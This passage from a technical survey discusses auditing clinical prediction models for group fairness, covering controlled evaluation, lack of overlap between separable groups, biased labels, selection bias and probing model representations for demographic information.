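Researchers disagree about whether unequal performance of a near-optimal model is unfair. Pfohl and colleagues call equal performance an unreliable measure of fairness when the data are representative but reflect real disparities. Their claim applies where accurate prediction for every group serves fairness, and they leave open when it does. Chen and colleagues treat differences in predictive performance as discriminatory in their analysis, but accept that in some domains they may not be discriminatory. Petersen and colleagues argue that equitable care requires hospitals to address the differences, but object to "leveling down", which equalizes performance by making predictions worse for the group that is easier to predict.

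Part of the disagreement is about what an audit should assess. If it assesses only how the model uses its inputs, a near-optimal model passes. If it assesses the whole service that patients receive, the choice of inputs counts too, and a hospital may be at fault for relying on a scan that works badly for women when a better one is available. The argument from separability applies only to how the model uses its inputs, so it cannot justify the choice of inputs. Whether that choice is justified depends more on the cost of a better measurement than on any property of the model.

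### Controlled evaluation

Pfohl and colleagues recommend combining the usual group-wise audit with controlled evaluation to explain a gap. The auditor chooses a control variable V, such as age, and compares performance on the group with performance on the whole population, reweighted so that V has the same distribution as in the group. If the two match, the difference in V explains the group's results.

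Let m be a measure of performance for one person, such as squared error, or 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. To evaluate group a, the auditor gives everyone in the population a weight proportional to P(A=a|V), the probability that a person with their value of V belongs to group a. The weighted average of m is M_a, and the test statistic is

T_a = E[m | A=a] − M_a

Suppose that two groups are the same size, but 80% of group 1 is young and 80% of group 2 is old. In both groups, the model is correct for 90% of young people and 70% of old people. Its accuracy is then 86% in group 1 and 74% in group 2. To evaluate group 2, the auditor gives every young person a weight of 0.2 and every old person a weight of 0.8, whichever group they belong to. The reweighted population is 80% old and has an accuracy of 74%, the same as group 2, so T_a is zero and age explains the gap.

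Now suppose the model is right about only 60% of the old people in group 2. Accuracy in that group falls to 66%. Accuracy in the reweighted population also falls, to 67.6%, because four fifths of the old people in it come from group 2. T_a is therefore only −1.6 percentage points, although the model is 10 points less accurate for old people in group 2 than for those in group 1. The statistic compares a group with a population that includes the group, so it understates differences wherever the group makes up most of the people with a given value of V.

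What the test shows depends on the control variable V. If T_a differs from zero by more than chance variation, the joint distribution of the score and the outcome depends on the group, given V.

| Control variable | Condition tested | When an ideal group-blind model meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Features, X | For a group-blind model, the outcome is independent of the group given the features | Covariate shift |
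| Outcome, Y | Separation | Label shift |
| Score, R | Sufficiency | Covariate shift |

An ideal group-aware model always satisfies sufficiency, so it passes the test that controls for R however the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues add that separable groups behave like groups under covariate shift, so controlling for X should explain the performance gap between them.

They also warn that the method can mislead when the model fits the data poorly. Under covariate shift, people with the same features X have the same risk and the same group-blind score, so the performance gap between groups is zero after controlling for X, whether the model is good or bad.

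Pfohl and colleagues train a classifier to predict the group from V and use its probabilities as weights. They compute confidence intervals by resampling the test data 10,000 times with these weights fixed, so the intervals don't account for error in the weights. They could instead have reweighted the group to resemble the population, with weights proportional to 1/P(A=a|V), but a few people can then dominate the result. In the separable simulation, a member of group 1 at the centre of group 0 would have a weight of about 3,000. Weights between 0 and 1 avoid this instability, but the auditor then doesn't see the very large weights that would have revealed the lack of overlap.

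### Why controlling for the features gives zero

In the earlier logistic regression, the features determine the group. When group 1 makes up 90% of patients, the regression applies group 1's rule to everybody and is right about only 10% of group 2.

To evaluate group 2 while controlling for the features, the auditor gives each member of group 2 a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0. The reweighted population is therefore group 2 itself, so both have an accuracy of 10% and T_a is zero. The features appear to explain a gap of 80 percentage points, even though the model uses the wrong rule for every member of group 2.

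The same thing happens approximately whenever groups are separable. Since the average of P(A=a|V) is P(A=a), we can write the statistic with V = X as

T_a = E[(1{A=a} − P(A=a|X)) × m] / P(A=a)

where 1{A=a} is 1 for members of group a and 0 for others. Let p_a be the posterior P(A=a|X). Among people with the same features, let m_a be the average of m for members of the group and m_o the average for the others. Averaging over these people first gives

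T_a = E[p_a(1 − p_a)(m_a − m_o)] / P(A=a)

If m lies between 0 and 1, the difference m_a − m_o lies between −1 and 1. Hence

|T_a| ≤ E[p_a(1 − p_a)] / P(A=a)

The right-hand side is the average of 1 − p_a among members of group a, which is close to zero if the group is separable from the others. It depends only on how well the features predict group membership, so the limit holds for any model and any causal process. The limit grows in proportion to the metric's range. Log loss is unbounded, but it stays below 4.7 if every score lies between 0.01 and 0.99.

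A T_a near zero is thus almost guaranteed for separable groups, so it is weak evidence about whether the groups share an outcome link. This reading follows from the definition of T_a. Pfohl and colleagues do not state it, and they present the near-zero values in their separable simulation as agreement with their theory.

In that simulation, the two outcome links slope in opposite directions. The limit on T_a is 0.034 for each group. The next table shows squared errors for the population-optimal predictor and for a model that applies group 0's link to everybody, calculated from the simulation's formulas by numerical integration.

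| Model | Squared error in group 0 | Squared error in group 1 | Size of T_a, controlling for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-optimal | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.0006 |
| Group 0's link for everyone | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

The second model's predictions would be very poor for group 1, where a typical member has a risk of 0.12 but receives a score of 0.75. Guessing 0.5 for everybody would halve the squared error in this group. Yet controlling for the features removes the gap for both models, and with 20,000 test cases an auditor could hardly distinguish either value of T_a from zero.

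The test is more useful when its value is clearly different from zero. A group-blind model gives people with the same features the same score, so such a value means that their outcomes differ by group. The value can only arise if the groups overlap.

### What controlling for the score still tests

People from groups that have no features in common can still have the same score, R. For example, a man and a woman with very different X-rays can both have a pneumonia risk score of 30%. An auditor can therefore compare people from separable groups at the same value of R and check whether the outcome rate is the same in each group.

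The logistic regression gives half of each group a score of 0.82 and the other half 0.18. Because the score is independent of group, controlling for it gives everyone the same weight, and the reweighted population is the whole population. The model's accuracy is 82% in that population and 10% in group 2, so T_a is −72 percentage points. For the ideal predictor, which has 90% accuracy in each group, T_a is zero. An auditor can therefore distinguish the two models by controlling for the score, but not by controlling for the features.

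But a poor model can pass this test, as the earlier regression that gave everyone a score of 0.5 does. The test also doesn't work if the score reveals the group. When the second model in the simulation applies group 0's link to everyone, the score rises steadily with x. Each score then corresponds to a single value of x, so controlling for R is the same as controlling for X, and T_a is again about 0.001.

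An auditor can detect the problem with this model by drawing a calibration curve, which plots the outcome rate against the score, for group 1 alone. Members of group 1 with a score of 0.75 have the outcome only 12% of the time. The curve requires no comparison with group 0, so it remains informative when the groups do not overlap.

Auditors can also still control for the outcome, because both groups normally include people with and without it. This tests for separation, which an optimal model usually violates when groups differ. A nonzero T_a here is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the model.

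### The census experiment

Pfohl and colleagues applied controlled evaluation to census records, where the groups probably overlap. They used about 950,000 Californian records to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year, and about 730,000 records of people with low incomes to predict who had public health insurance. The groups were Asian, Black, Hispanic, multiracial and white, with a small "Other" group for everyone else. The outcomes differed considerably between groups. Among the working adults, about 50% of white people and 20% of Hispanic people earned more than $50,000. Among the people with low incomes, 51% of Black people and 29% of Asian people had public insurance.

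For public insurance, the differences in performance generally remained after controlling for the features. People with the same recorded features therefore had different chances of being insured, depending on their race or ethnicity. Consistent with this, adding a group label improved predictions for nearly every group. The group-blind model also violated sufficiency for nearly all groups, although its miscalibration appeared to be minor.

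For income, controlling for the features explained more of the differences, and the group label improved predictions less. This may be because race and ethnicity add little to predictions of income that already use age, education, occupation and working hours. The income features might also separate the groups better, because they include place of birth, which is often a strong clue to ethnicity, while the insurance features record nativity and citizenship instead. Better separation would pull T_a towards zero even if the outcome links differed.

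### Comparing only the people whom groups share

Another approach is to compare groups only where they overlap. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed one for models that do worse on new data than on their training data, and it also works for two groups. If p(x) and q(x) are the two feature distributions, they define a shared distribution

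s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is large only where both p and q are. To estimate it, the auditor trains a classifier to tell the two populations apart and weights each person by the probability of belonging to the other one. People who are easy to classify then count for almost nothing.

Let L_P(x) and L_Q(x) be the model's average loss among people with features x in each population. The gap is the sum of three parts:

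- E_S[L_P] − E_P[L_P], the change in loss on moving from the first population to the shared one
- E_S[L_Q − L_P], the difference in loss between people with the same features, which reflects the outcome links
- E_Q[L_Q] − E_S[L_Q], the change in loss on moving from the shared population to the second one

Cai and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicted employment. The model was trained on data from West Virginia, and it was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which differs between the two states and affects employment. The method attributed 6.3 percentage points of the drop to the link between features and outcome, and only 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two changes in features. Adding education raised the model's accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

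In a second test, they trained a model only on people aged up to 25 and applied it to the general population. The method attributed 17.2 points of the drop to people unlike those in the training data and practically nothing to the outcome link. This was correct, because the training data came from the same population. But people over 25 would have contributed nothing to the link term whatever their outcomes, since the shared distribution excludes them. When groups are separable, the shared distribution excludes nearly everybody, so their outcomes can't affect the link term either.

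The method corrects one weakness of T_a. For two equally large groups, the middle part is T_a divided by its limit, so it measures the full difference among people in the overlap. In the separable simulation, however, those people are unusual for their groups. About two thirds of the shared distribution's weight lies within 0.5 of the midpoint between the groups, but only about 600 of each group's 10,000 test cases do. A member of group 0 in this region is between 1.5 and 2.5 standard deviations from the group's mean.

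The two links cross near the midpoint, so they nearly agree in the only place where an auditor can compare them. For the model that applies group 0's link to everyone, the method attributes only about 0.03 of the 0.30 gap to the difference in links, even though group 1 does worse because the model uses the wrong link for it. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise, but the people it is based on would be no more typical.

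Cai and colleagues state that the decomposition is invalid if the two populations have no features in common. Their statistical guarantees also assume strict overlap, which D'Amour and colleagues showed is very demanding when there are many features.

### Missing overlap in segregated neighbourhoods

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they try to separate the effects of poverty and segregation on health. In *Effects of Socioeconomic and Racial Residential Segregation on Preterm Birth*, Messer, Oakes and Mason (2010) studied 31,715 births in Durham and Wake counties, North Carolina, to learn whether a neighbourhood's poverty and its racial composition independently affected the risk of premature birth. They needed poor neighbourhoods with few Black residents and wealthy neighbourhoods with many.

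Messer and colleagues divided the 158 census tracts into quarters by deprivation and by the share of Black residents, separately in each county, which gave 16 combinations per county. Only one tract in the two counties was in both the most deprived quarter and the quarter with the fewest Black residents, and none was in both the least deprived quarter and the quarter with the most Black residents. After they excluded combinations with too few women or too few premature births, between four and eight of the 16 remained, depending on the county and the women's race. This surprised them because they had expected these counties to be less segregated than many others.

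A standard regression nonetheless produced an estimate for every combination. In Wake County, it estimated that Black women in the least deprived tracts with the most Black residents had 1.3 times the odds of premature birth of Black women in the least deprived tracts with the fewest, although the county had no tracts of the former kind. The confidence intervals were of little use in detecting that the combination was empty. For white women, the upper limit was 1.6 times the lower limit both for this combination and for the most deprived tracts with the most Black residents, of which there were 20.

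Where data were missing, the regression relied on the assumption that poverty and racial composition had separate effects that combined in the same way everywhere. An auditor who uses a regression to adjust a performance gap for dozens of features makes a similar assumption. Without overlap, controlled evaluation on the features gives a zero that would have appeared anyway, while a regression can give a precise-looking number that depends more on its formula than on the data.

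Messer and colleagues call the problem structural confounding because it comes from the way society sorts people into neighbourhoods. More data from the same society would probably not help much, because it would lack the same kinds of neighbourhoods.

### What an auditor can do instead

Controlling for fewer variables often restores overlap, and it can also reduce included-variable bias. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this bias with a court case. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. The US Supreme Court later found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have made the racial disparity look smaller, even though the diploma rule caused it. Controlling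 for every feature that reveals the group is an extreme form of the same bias.

Jung and colleagues propose controlling only for risk when studying decisions. They estimate each person's risk from all the available information, including group membership, and then compare how often people with similar risk receive a given decision. In 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, they found that officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying one. This disparity was substantially larger than the one estimated with a regression on all the recorded variables. Because risk is a single number, groups can overlap in risk even when their features are completely different.

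Leaving out a relevant variable can also distort the comparison, so an auditor needs a reason to include or exclude each one. Age and disease severity may be sensible controls for a diagnostic model because they affect how hard the diagnosis is. The pixels of an X-ray are a poor control because they contain every difference the image shows between men and women.

The choice of controls also changes the explanation. Cai and colleagues compared two models that classify satellite images, an ordinary one and one trained to represent old and new images similarly. Both were about 7 points less accurate on later images. When the researchers controlled for each model's internal representation, their method attributed the ordinary model's entire drop to changes in features, but it attributed 5.3 points of the other model's drop to changes in how features relate to the outcome. Increasing the overlap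 between representations of old and new images changed how the drop was attributed but did not remove it.

Collecting data from the sparse region can help if suitable people exist. An auditor who suspects that one group's scans come from older machines could obtain scans of both groups from the same machine, matched by age and stage of disease. Messer and colleagues suggest that targeted collection might succeed where a larger ordinary sample would not. But few men have chest X-rays that look like women's, so auditors have to match on variables that can be similar in both groups.

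Finally, an audit report can state how much the groups overlap, as Messer and colleagues recommend for studies of neighbourhoods. With a few categories, a table of how many people from each group are in each category is enough. With many features, the auditor can report the share of each group whose posterior lies between 0.1 and 0.9, along with the limit on T_a. In the separable simulation, this share is 7% in each group and the limit is 0.034. If the mean of group 1 is 0 instead of 2, the share is 52% and the limit is about 0.22. A T_a of 0.001 would be fairly good evidence of similar performance among comparable people when the mean is 0, but almost none when it is 2.

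## Biased labels and whether a group-wise audit detects them

Hospital records show what a doctor diagnosed, or what a program extracted from the doctor's report, which may differ from the patient's true condition. They can also be less reliable for one group than for another. Jones and Glocker give the example of a hospital that uses a language model to turn radiology reports into disease labels. If the model handles some languages badly, patients whose reports are in those languages get less accurate labels. This kind of label bias doesn't change the images, and in the data it can look exactly like a real difference in how common a disease is. Separability affects who the bias harms and whether an audit can detect it.

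### How wrong labels affect a model's scores

Suppose that in each of two groups, 90% of people with a certain type of chest image have a disease. Doctors diagnosed everyone correctly in the first group but recorded half of the ill people as healthy in the second. The recorded risk for that type of image is therefore 90% in the first group and 45% in the second.

If the groups are separable, a model can learn both figures. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags everyone with this image in the correctly labelled group and nobody in the mislabelled group. An audit that uses correct outcomes would easily find the problem.

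If the features contain no information about the group, everyone with the image gets the same score, the average of 0.90 and 0.45 weighted by group size. If the groups are the same size, the score is 0.675, so the model flags everyone with the image and the wrong labels don't change its decisions at this threshold. If the mislabelled group is 90% of the population, the score is 0.495, so the model misses every ill person with this image in both groups. Even an audit with correct outcomes would find no gap between the groups, although it would show that the model performs badly for both.

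The weighted-average formula, from which Jones and colleagues derive these two extremes, also covers the cases in between. Let q be the true risk, ν the share of the mislabelled group's ill members whom doctors recorded as healthy, and p the posterior probability of belonging to that group. Then

score = q × (1 − νp)

In the example, the score drops below 0.5 when p is above 8/9. The next table shows how many people with the image get a score below 0.5 if the groups are the same size and the clues to group membership follow normal distributions.

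| AUC for telling the groups apart | Missed in the mislabelled group | Missed in the correctly labelled group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 12% | 1% |
| 0.89 | 37% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 1% |

The few people missed in the correctly labelled group are those whose features look like the other group's.

Milder label bias changes fewer decisions. Even when the groups are perfectly separable, the score for this image stays above 0.5 unless doctors overlook more than four ninths of the ill people. If they overlook a quarter of them, only people with a true risk between 0.50 and 0.67 fall below the threshold.

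### When the audit uses the same wrong labels

Auditors often have no better records than the developer had. For people with the image in the example, the table compares the model's accuracy measured against the correct outcomes with its accuracy measured against the recorded ones. Each pair lists the mislabelled group first.

| Groups | Scores | Accuracy on correct outcomes | Accuracy on recorded outcomes |
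|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | 0.45, 0.90 | 10%, 90% | 55%, 90% |
| Inseparable, equal in size | 0.675, 0.675 | 90%, 90% | 45%, 90% |
| Inseparable, 90% mislabelled | 0.495, 0.495 | 10%, 10% | 55%, 10% |

When the groups are separable, 45% of the people in the mislabelled group who have the image are ill according to the records, and their score is 0.45. This score therefore looks perfectly calibrated, as does the other group's score of 0.90. The recorded accuracies still differ, but the auditor would probably conclude that the disease is harder to predict in the mislabelled group, since neither adding a group label nor training a separate model would improve predictions of the recorded outcomes.

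When the groups are inseparable, the recorded outcomes are even more misleading. If the groups are the same size, the model performs equally well on both, but the audit shows a gap of 45 percentage points. If 90% of people belong to the mislabelled group, the model performs equally badly on both groups, but in the audit it appears to perform worse on the correctly labelled group.

An independent expert could expose the error by re-reading a few images from people recorded as healthy. Of every 100 people in the mislabelled group who have this image, 55 are recorded as healthy, and 45 of those 55 are ill. In the correctly labelled group, 10 of every 100 such people are recorded as healthy, and all 10 are.

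The true positive rate is more robust than accuracy if doctors overlook ill people at random. The ill people they do diagnose are then a random sample of all the ill people in their group, so the model flags the same share of both. In the separable case, the true positive rate for this image is 0% in the mislabelled group and 100% in the other, whichever labels the auditor uses. Missed diagnoses still distort the false positive rate. Suppose half of a group is ill, and a model flags 80% of the ill people and 10% of the healthy ones. If half of the ill people are recorded as healthy, the false positive rate appears to be 33% instead of 10%.

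Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, use this property to repair a model. They assume that the outcome is equally common and equally predictable in both groups, and that the classifier can use group membership or infer it from rich data. Choosing the classifier with the fewest recorded errors, subject to equal true positive rates on the recorded labels, then gives the classifier that is best for the true outcomes if

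(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

Here r is the mislabelled group's share of people and η is the error rate of the best classifier. With η = 0.1 and half of the cases overlooked, the left-hand side is 0.35 for groups of equal size, so the repair works. If the mislabelled group is 90% of people, the left-hand side falls to −0.01, and the method selects a classifier that predicts everyone is healthy because that produces fewer recorded errors.

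Both label bias and different risk distributions can cause a gap in true positive rates between groups. An auditor who has only the recorded data cannot tell which is responsible.

Errors in records are often not random either. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, re-examine the dispute over COMPAS, where the records show who was rearrested rather than who reoffended. They cite evidence that Black Americans are more than twice as likely as white Americans to be arrested for drug offences, although surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely to use or sell drugs. The records may therefore miss a larger share of white reoffenders than of Black reoffenders.

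Measured against recorded outcomes, COMPAS had a false positive rate of 23% for white defendants, lower than for Black defendants, and a false negative rate of 48%, higher than for Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues examine how these gaps would change if some white defendants had reoffended without being caught, assuming the records of Black defendants are complete. The true gap in false positive rates can be smaller than the recorded one only if COMPAS labelled fewer than 23% of these hidden reoffenders as high risk, and the true gap in false negative rates can be smaller only if it labelled more than 52% of them as high risk. Both conditions cannot hold, so at least one of the gaps must be at least as large as recorded. If the share is between 23% and 52%, both gaps are larger than recorded.

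Some critics of ProPublica's analysis attribute the unequal error rates to unequal rates of reoffending. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by assuming that 12% of white defendants had reoffended undetected, which would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal. The disparities in error rates grew for most ways of dividing these defendants between high and low scores.

### Mislabelling medical images on purpose

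To test the effect of separability on real images, Jones and colleagues took the eleven patient groupings whose separability they had measured and, in the training data for each, relabelled a random 25% of one group's ill patients as healthy. Depending on the grouping, the affected group was women, patients aged 60 and over, non-white patients or patients with darker skin. They trained ten diagnostic models on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them on the original labels.

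In the groupings with a separability AUC below 0.9, neither group lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unharmed. The researchers repeated the experiment with other rates of mislabelling, using three models for each, and the datasets kept roughly the same order. They think the less separable groups were resilient because the model could learn the right rule for everyone from the correctly labelled patients.

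When Jones and colleagues mislabelled women in the MIMIC chest X-rays, accuracy also fell significantly for men, whose labels were correct. The theory did not predict this. The researchers believe the wrong labels led the model to learn separate rules for men and women, leaving fewer images to learn each rule from. Their finding that models trained on biased labels encoded information about the group fits this explanation but does not establish it. Sex is almost as easy to predict in the CheXpert X-rays, yet accuracy for men did not fall significantly there.

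The experiment supports the theory, but the datasets differed in more than separability. All the groupings with separability above 0.9 come from two collections of chest X-rays with more than 120,000 images each. The others come from collections of 420 to 16,012 images of skin or the back of the eye, in which a small loss is harder to detect. Disease is also far more common in the X-ray collections. About 91% of the women in CheXpert have a positive label, compared with 12% of the women in the skin collection HAM10000. If a model missed an extra tenth of the ill women, its accuracy for women would fall by 9 percentage points in CheXpert but by only 1 in HAM10000. Part of the apparent effect of separability may therefore come from measuring performance by accuracy.

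### The same mammograms, grouped in two ways

A cleaner test would keep the images fixed and change only the groups. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, did this with about 192,000 mammograms, training models to recognise dense breast tissue. They first grouped the images by scanner maker, which a network could identify with an AUC of 1.00. They then divided the same images at random into three equal groups, which a network could not tell apart (AUC 0.50).

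They biased the training labels in one group at a time by relabeling 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as not dense. They measured performance against correct labels. They set each model's threshold so that it would flag 10% of the non-dense images in a validation set, whose labels were either clean or biased in the same way as the training labels. The table gives the true positive rates, which were between 0.91 and 0.93 in every group when the training labels were clean.

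| Mislabelled group | Share of images | Its rate, clean threshold | Its rate, biased threshold | Other groups' rates, biased threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random third | 33% | 0.910 | 0.826 | 0.826–0.828 |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.750 | 0.728 | 0.904–0.910 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.780 | 0.726 | 0.901–0.931 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.898 | 0.518 | 0.828–0.844 |

When the mislabelled group was a random third, all three groups had nearly the same results, so comparing them would not reveal the mislabelling. Mislabelling a small group of separable images lowered that group's results by 13 to 20 percentage points and the other groups' results only a little. Cleaning the validation labels barely helped, because the much larger Hologic group largely determined the threshold.

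The threshold mattered a great deal when the mislabelled group was Hologic. *How to be fair?* (2024) helps to explain why. It proves that if the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true outcome, the recorded risk within each group is a linear function of the true risk. When doctors overlook half of a group's cases, for example, every recorded risk in the group is half the true one. The patients stay in the same order, so an ideal model for separable groups still ranks the mislabelled group correctly, and a lower threshold would restore the right decisions. In the mammograms, only some of the dense images were at risk of a wrong label, but the same reasoning applies approximately. A threshold set on clean labels moved down with the Hologic scores, and the model found 90% of the dense images.

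With biased validation labels, the threshold moved the other way. If 30% of the Hologic patients in the affected category have the wrong label, about 19% of all images labelled non-dense are really dense. Each of these images that the model correctly flags counts as a false positive. To keep the false positive rate at 10%, the model can flag at most about half of them, even if it flags no truly non-dense images. The true positive rate of 0.518 therefore results largely from the rule for choosing the threshold.

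The wrong Hologic labels also shifted the model's internal features for Fujifilm and GE images, even though those images had correct labels and were perfectly distinguishable from Hologic images. Stanley and colleagues suggest that wrong labels were so common in training that the model applied the faulty pattern to the whole dataset.

The researchers grouped the data by scanner maker rather than by demographics, and they tested only one rate of mislabelling in one direction. It is an open question whether demographic groups of similar size and separability would behave the same way.

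### Outlines that are wrong for one group

Segmentation models outline an object in an image instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Annotators can bias the labels by drawing outlines too tightly or too loosely for one group. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied this with 30,000 photographs of faces. They shrank the outlines for some of the women and left those for the men unchanged.

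They measured performance as the area inside both the model's outline and the reference outline, divided by the area inside at least one of them. The next table gives the performance gap between men and women in percentage points.

| Women's outlines shrunk | Gap on correct outlines | Gap on recorded outlines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| 100% | 21.0 | 2.6 |

As the labels got worse, the true gap grew but the measured gap shrank. When half of the women's outlines are wrong, the records are inconsistent, so no model can match them all. Once all of them are wrong, the model learns to draw small outlines for women, and these match the records, much as the score of 0.45 did in the earlier example.

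An audit against the recorded outlines can also make a successful repair look like a failure. Parikh and colleagues trained a model with adjustable settings for each group's style of outline, then applied the men's settings to everyone. With half of the women's outlines shrunk, this reduced the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5 but raised the measured gap from 11.5 to 12.0.

To look for label bias without correct outlines, Parikh and colleagues adapted a method called confident learning, which looks for labels that a model confidently contradicts. It works as follows:

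1. Divide the images into five parts, and predict the pixels in each part with a model trained on the other four.
2. For each class (object or background), set a confidence threshold equal to the average probability that the model gives to that class among pixels with that label.
3. Count a pixel as a suspected error if the model's prediction passes the threshold for one class and the label names the other.
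4. Divide the number of suspected errors in each image by the area that either the label or the prediction marks as object, and average the results within each group.

The method also measures the direction of the bias, giving a negative value when labels mark too little of the object and a positive value when they mark too much.

With no outlines altered, the suspected error rate for women was 3.1%. It rose to 9.3% when a quarter of their outlines were too small and to 15.0% when half were, while the rate for men stayed around 3%. With half of the outlines shrunk, the direction was −6.1%, the negative sign correctly indicating that the outlines were too small. The results hardly changed when the researchers made the model overconfident or underconfident, because the thresholds adjust to the model's average confidence.

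The method is weakest when all of a group's labels are biased. When all of the women's outlines were shrunk, the direction weakened to −2.9% and the ratio between the groups' error rates fell, because the model had learned to draw smaller outlines for women and its outlines no longer conflicted with the labels. The same kind of model had error rates of 18.4% for women and 2.2% for men when compared with correct outlines, so a verified sample would have exposed the problem.

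The method can also miss bias that affects both groups. In a smaller experiment, 85% of the women's outlines and 65% of the men's came from simulated annotators who drew them too small. The true gap was 8.9 points, but the measured gap was 0.7 and the ratio of suspected error rates was 0.98, so neither check detected the bias.

A high rate of suspected errors does not prove label bias either. In a collection of skin lesion images to which the researchers had added no errors, the rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin. Annotators may have drawn worse outlines on darker skin, or the lesions may have been harder for the model to outline. Parikh and colleagues therefore treat the results as a reason for expert inspection rather than as estimates of the true error rate.

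### When people are missing from the data

Records can also mislead because some people never enter them. A hospital's data may contain few ill members of a group that tends to seek treatment elsewhere, even if every diagnosis in the data is correct. Pfohl and colleagues work out when a predictor that is optimal for the selected people is also optimal for the whole population. The answer follows from Bayes' rule:

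odds in the data = true odds × P(selected | ill, x, a) / P(selected | healthy, x, a)

If ill and healthy people with the same features and group are equally likely to enter the data, the ratio is 1 and the group-optimal predictor is unaffected. The table gives the results for this predictor in the whole population.

| Selection depends on | Scores still calibrated? | Same score, same risk in every group? |
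|---|---|---|
| Features, group or both | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome only | No | Yes |
| Outcome and group | No | No |
| Outcome and features | No | No |

If selection depends on the group alone, it changes the relative sizes of the groups, and therefore the weights in a group-blind predictor's population-optimal score. This matters when the groups overlap and have different outcome links, but a moderate change in group sizes hardly affects the scores of separable groups.

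Selection on the outcome alone multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, 80% of the people with the outcome and 40% of those without it enter the data. The odds double, so a true risk of 0.50 appears as 0.67 in both groups. The scores are too high, but people with the same score still have the same true risk. A developer who knows how common the outcome is in the whole population can calculate the factor and correct every score.

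If selection depends on both outcome and group, the factor differs between the groups. In the simulation described earlier, in which ill people from one group are half as likely to enter the data as ill people from the other, the factor is 0.63 for one group and 0.31 for the other. The same score then corresponds to different risks in the two groups, so a single correction cannot fix both groups' scores. A developer cannot estimate the two factors from the selected data alone, because a group with many missing cases looks the same as a group in which the outcome is rare. Correcting the scores would require each group's true base rate from another source.

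Missing cases distort a model less than the same number of mislabelled ones. If half of a group's ill patients are missing from the data, a true risk of 0.90 appears as 0.82, whereas mislabelling half of them as healthy reduces it to 0.45. Mislabelling has a larger effect because it adds a false healthy case as well as removing an ill one. At a threshold of 0.5, omitting half of the ill patients has the same effect on an ideal model's decisions as mislabelling a quarter of them.

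## Whether readable group information in a model is a sign of unfairness

An auditor who cannot trust the recorded outcomes may instead check whether a person's group can be predicted from the model's internal representation, and treat success as a warning of bias. This check is easy to run and needs only group labels, not diagnoses. But success doesn't by itself show that the model is unfair, because a model can contain group information without using it, and a good model sometimes has to use it.

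### How a probe works

A neural network that diagnoses disease from images has two parts. The backbone turns each image into an internal representation, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred. The final layer computes a score as a weighted sum of these numbers. To probe the network for the group, an auditor freezes the backbone, replaces the final layer, and trains only the new layer to predict the group. The new layer's AUC on people outside the training data measures decodability.

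Reading a high AUC as evidence of unfairness runs together three separate claims:

- The inputs reveal the group (separability).
- The representation encodes the group (decodability).
- The model's predictions depend on the group in a way they should not.

A representation can encode the group only if the inputs reveal it, but neither separability nor decodability implies that the model's predictions depend improperly on the group. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, d + g and d − g, where d reflects the disease, g reflects the group, and the two are unrelated. A final layer that adds the numbers gets 2d, and a probe that subtracts them gets 2g. The probe predicts the group perfectly, although the model's score contains no information about it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) makes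 the same point with a task in which the same two features, weighted differently, identify both an object's colour and its shape. It concludes that a successful probe is not enough to show that the final layer uses the information.

A failed probe does not show that the model makes no use of group information, either. In the earlier example of a test whose result has opposite meanings in two groups, the ideal model gives half of each group a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. If the representation contained only this score, a probe could not predict the group better than chance, even though the model applies a different rule to each group. The same is true of the scores from the faulty logistic regression, which was right about only 10% of group 2, so probing the scores could not distinguish the two models.

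### Encoding and biased labels

Jones and colleagues probed the models from their mislabelling experiment for group information. The models trained on biased labels encoded significantly more of it when the groups were more separable. They found no significant association in the models trained on the original labels, and conclude that these models do not appear to exploit group information.

The weighted-average formula suggests why a model might learn to encode group information. When the records understate risk in one group, telling the groups apart helps the model predict the records, so training favors encoding the group wherever the images reveal it. If the labels are correct and the disease looks the same and is equally common in both groups, knowing the group no longer improves the predictions.

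The experiment does not support using a probe to detect biased labels, though with only eleven groupings, the lack of a significant association is weak evidence that there is none. Networks also encode groups for reasons unrelated to diagnosis. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, probed DINOv2, a general-purpose network trained on ordinary photographs, and predicted patients' sex from its representations of chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.98. Wrong diagnoses cannot explain this result, because DINOv2's training included no diagnoses.

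### The correlation between encoding and error gaps

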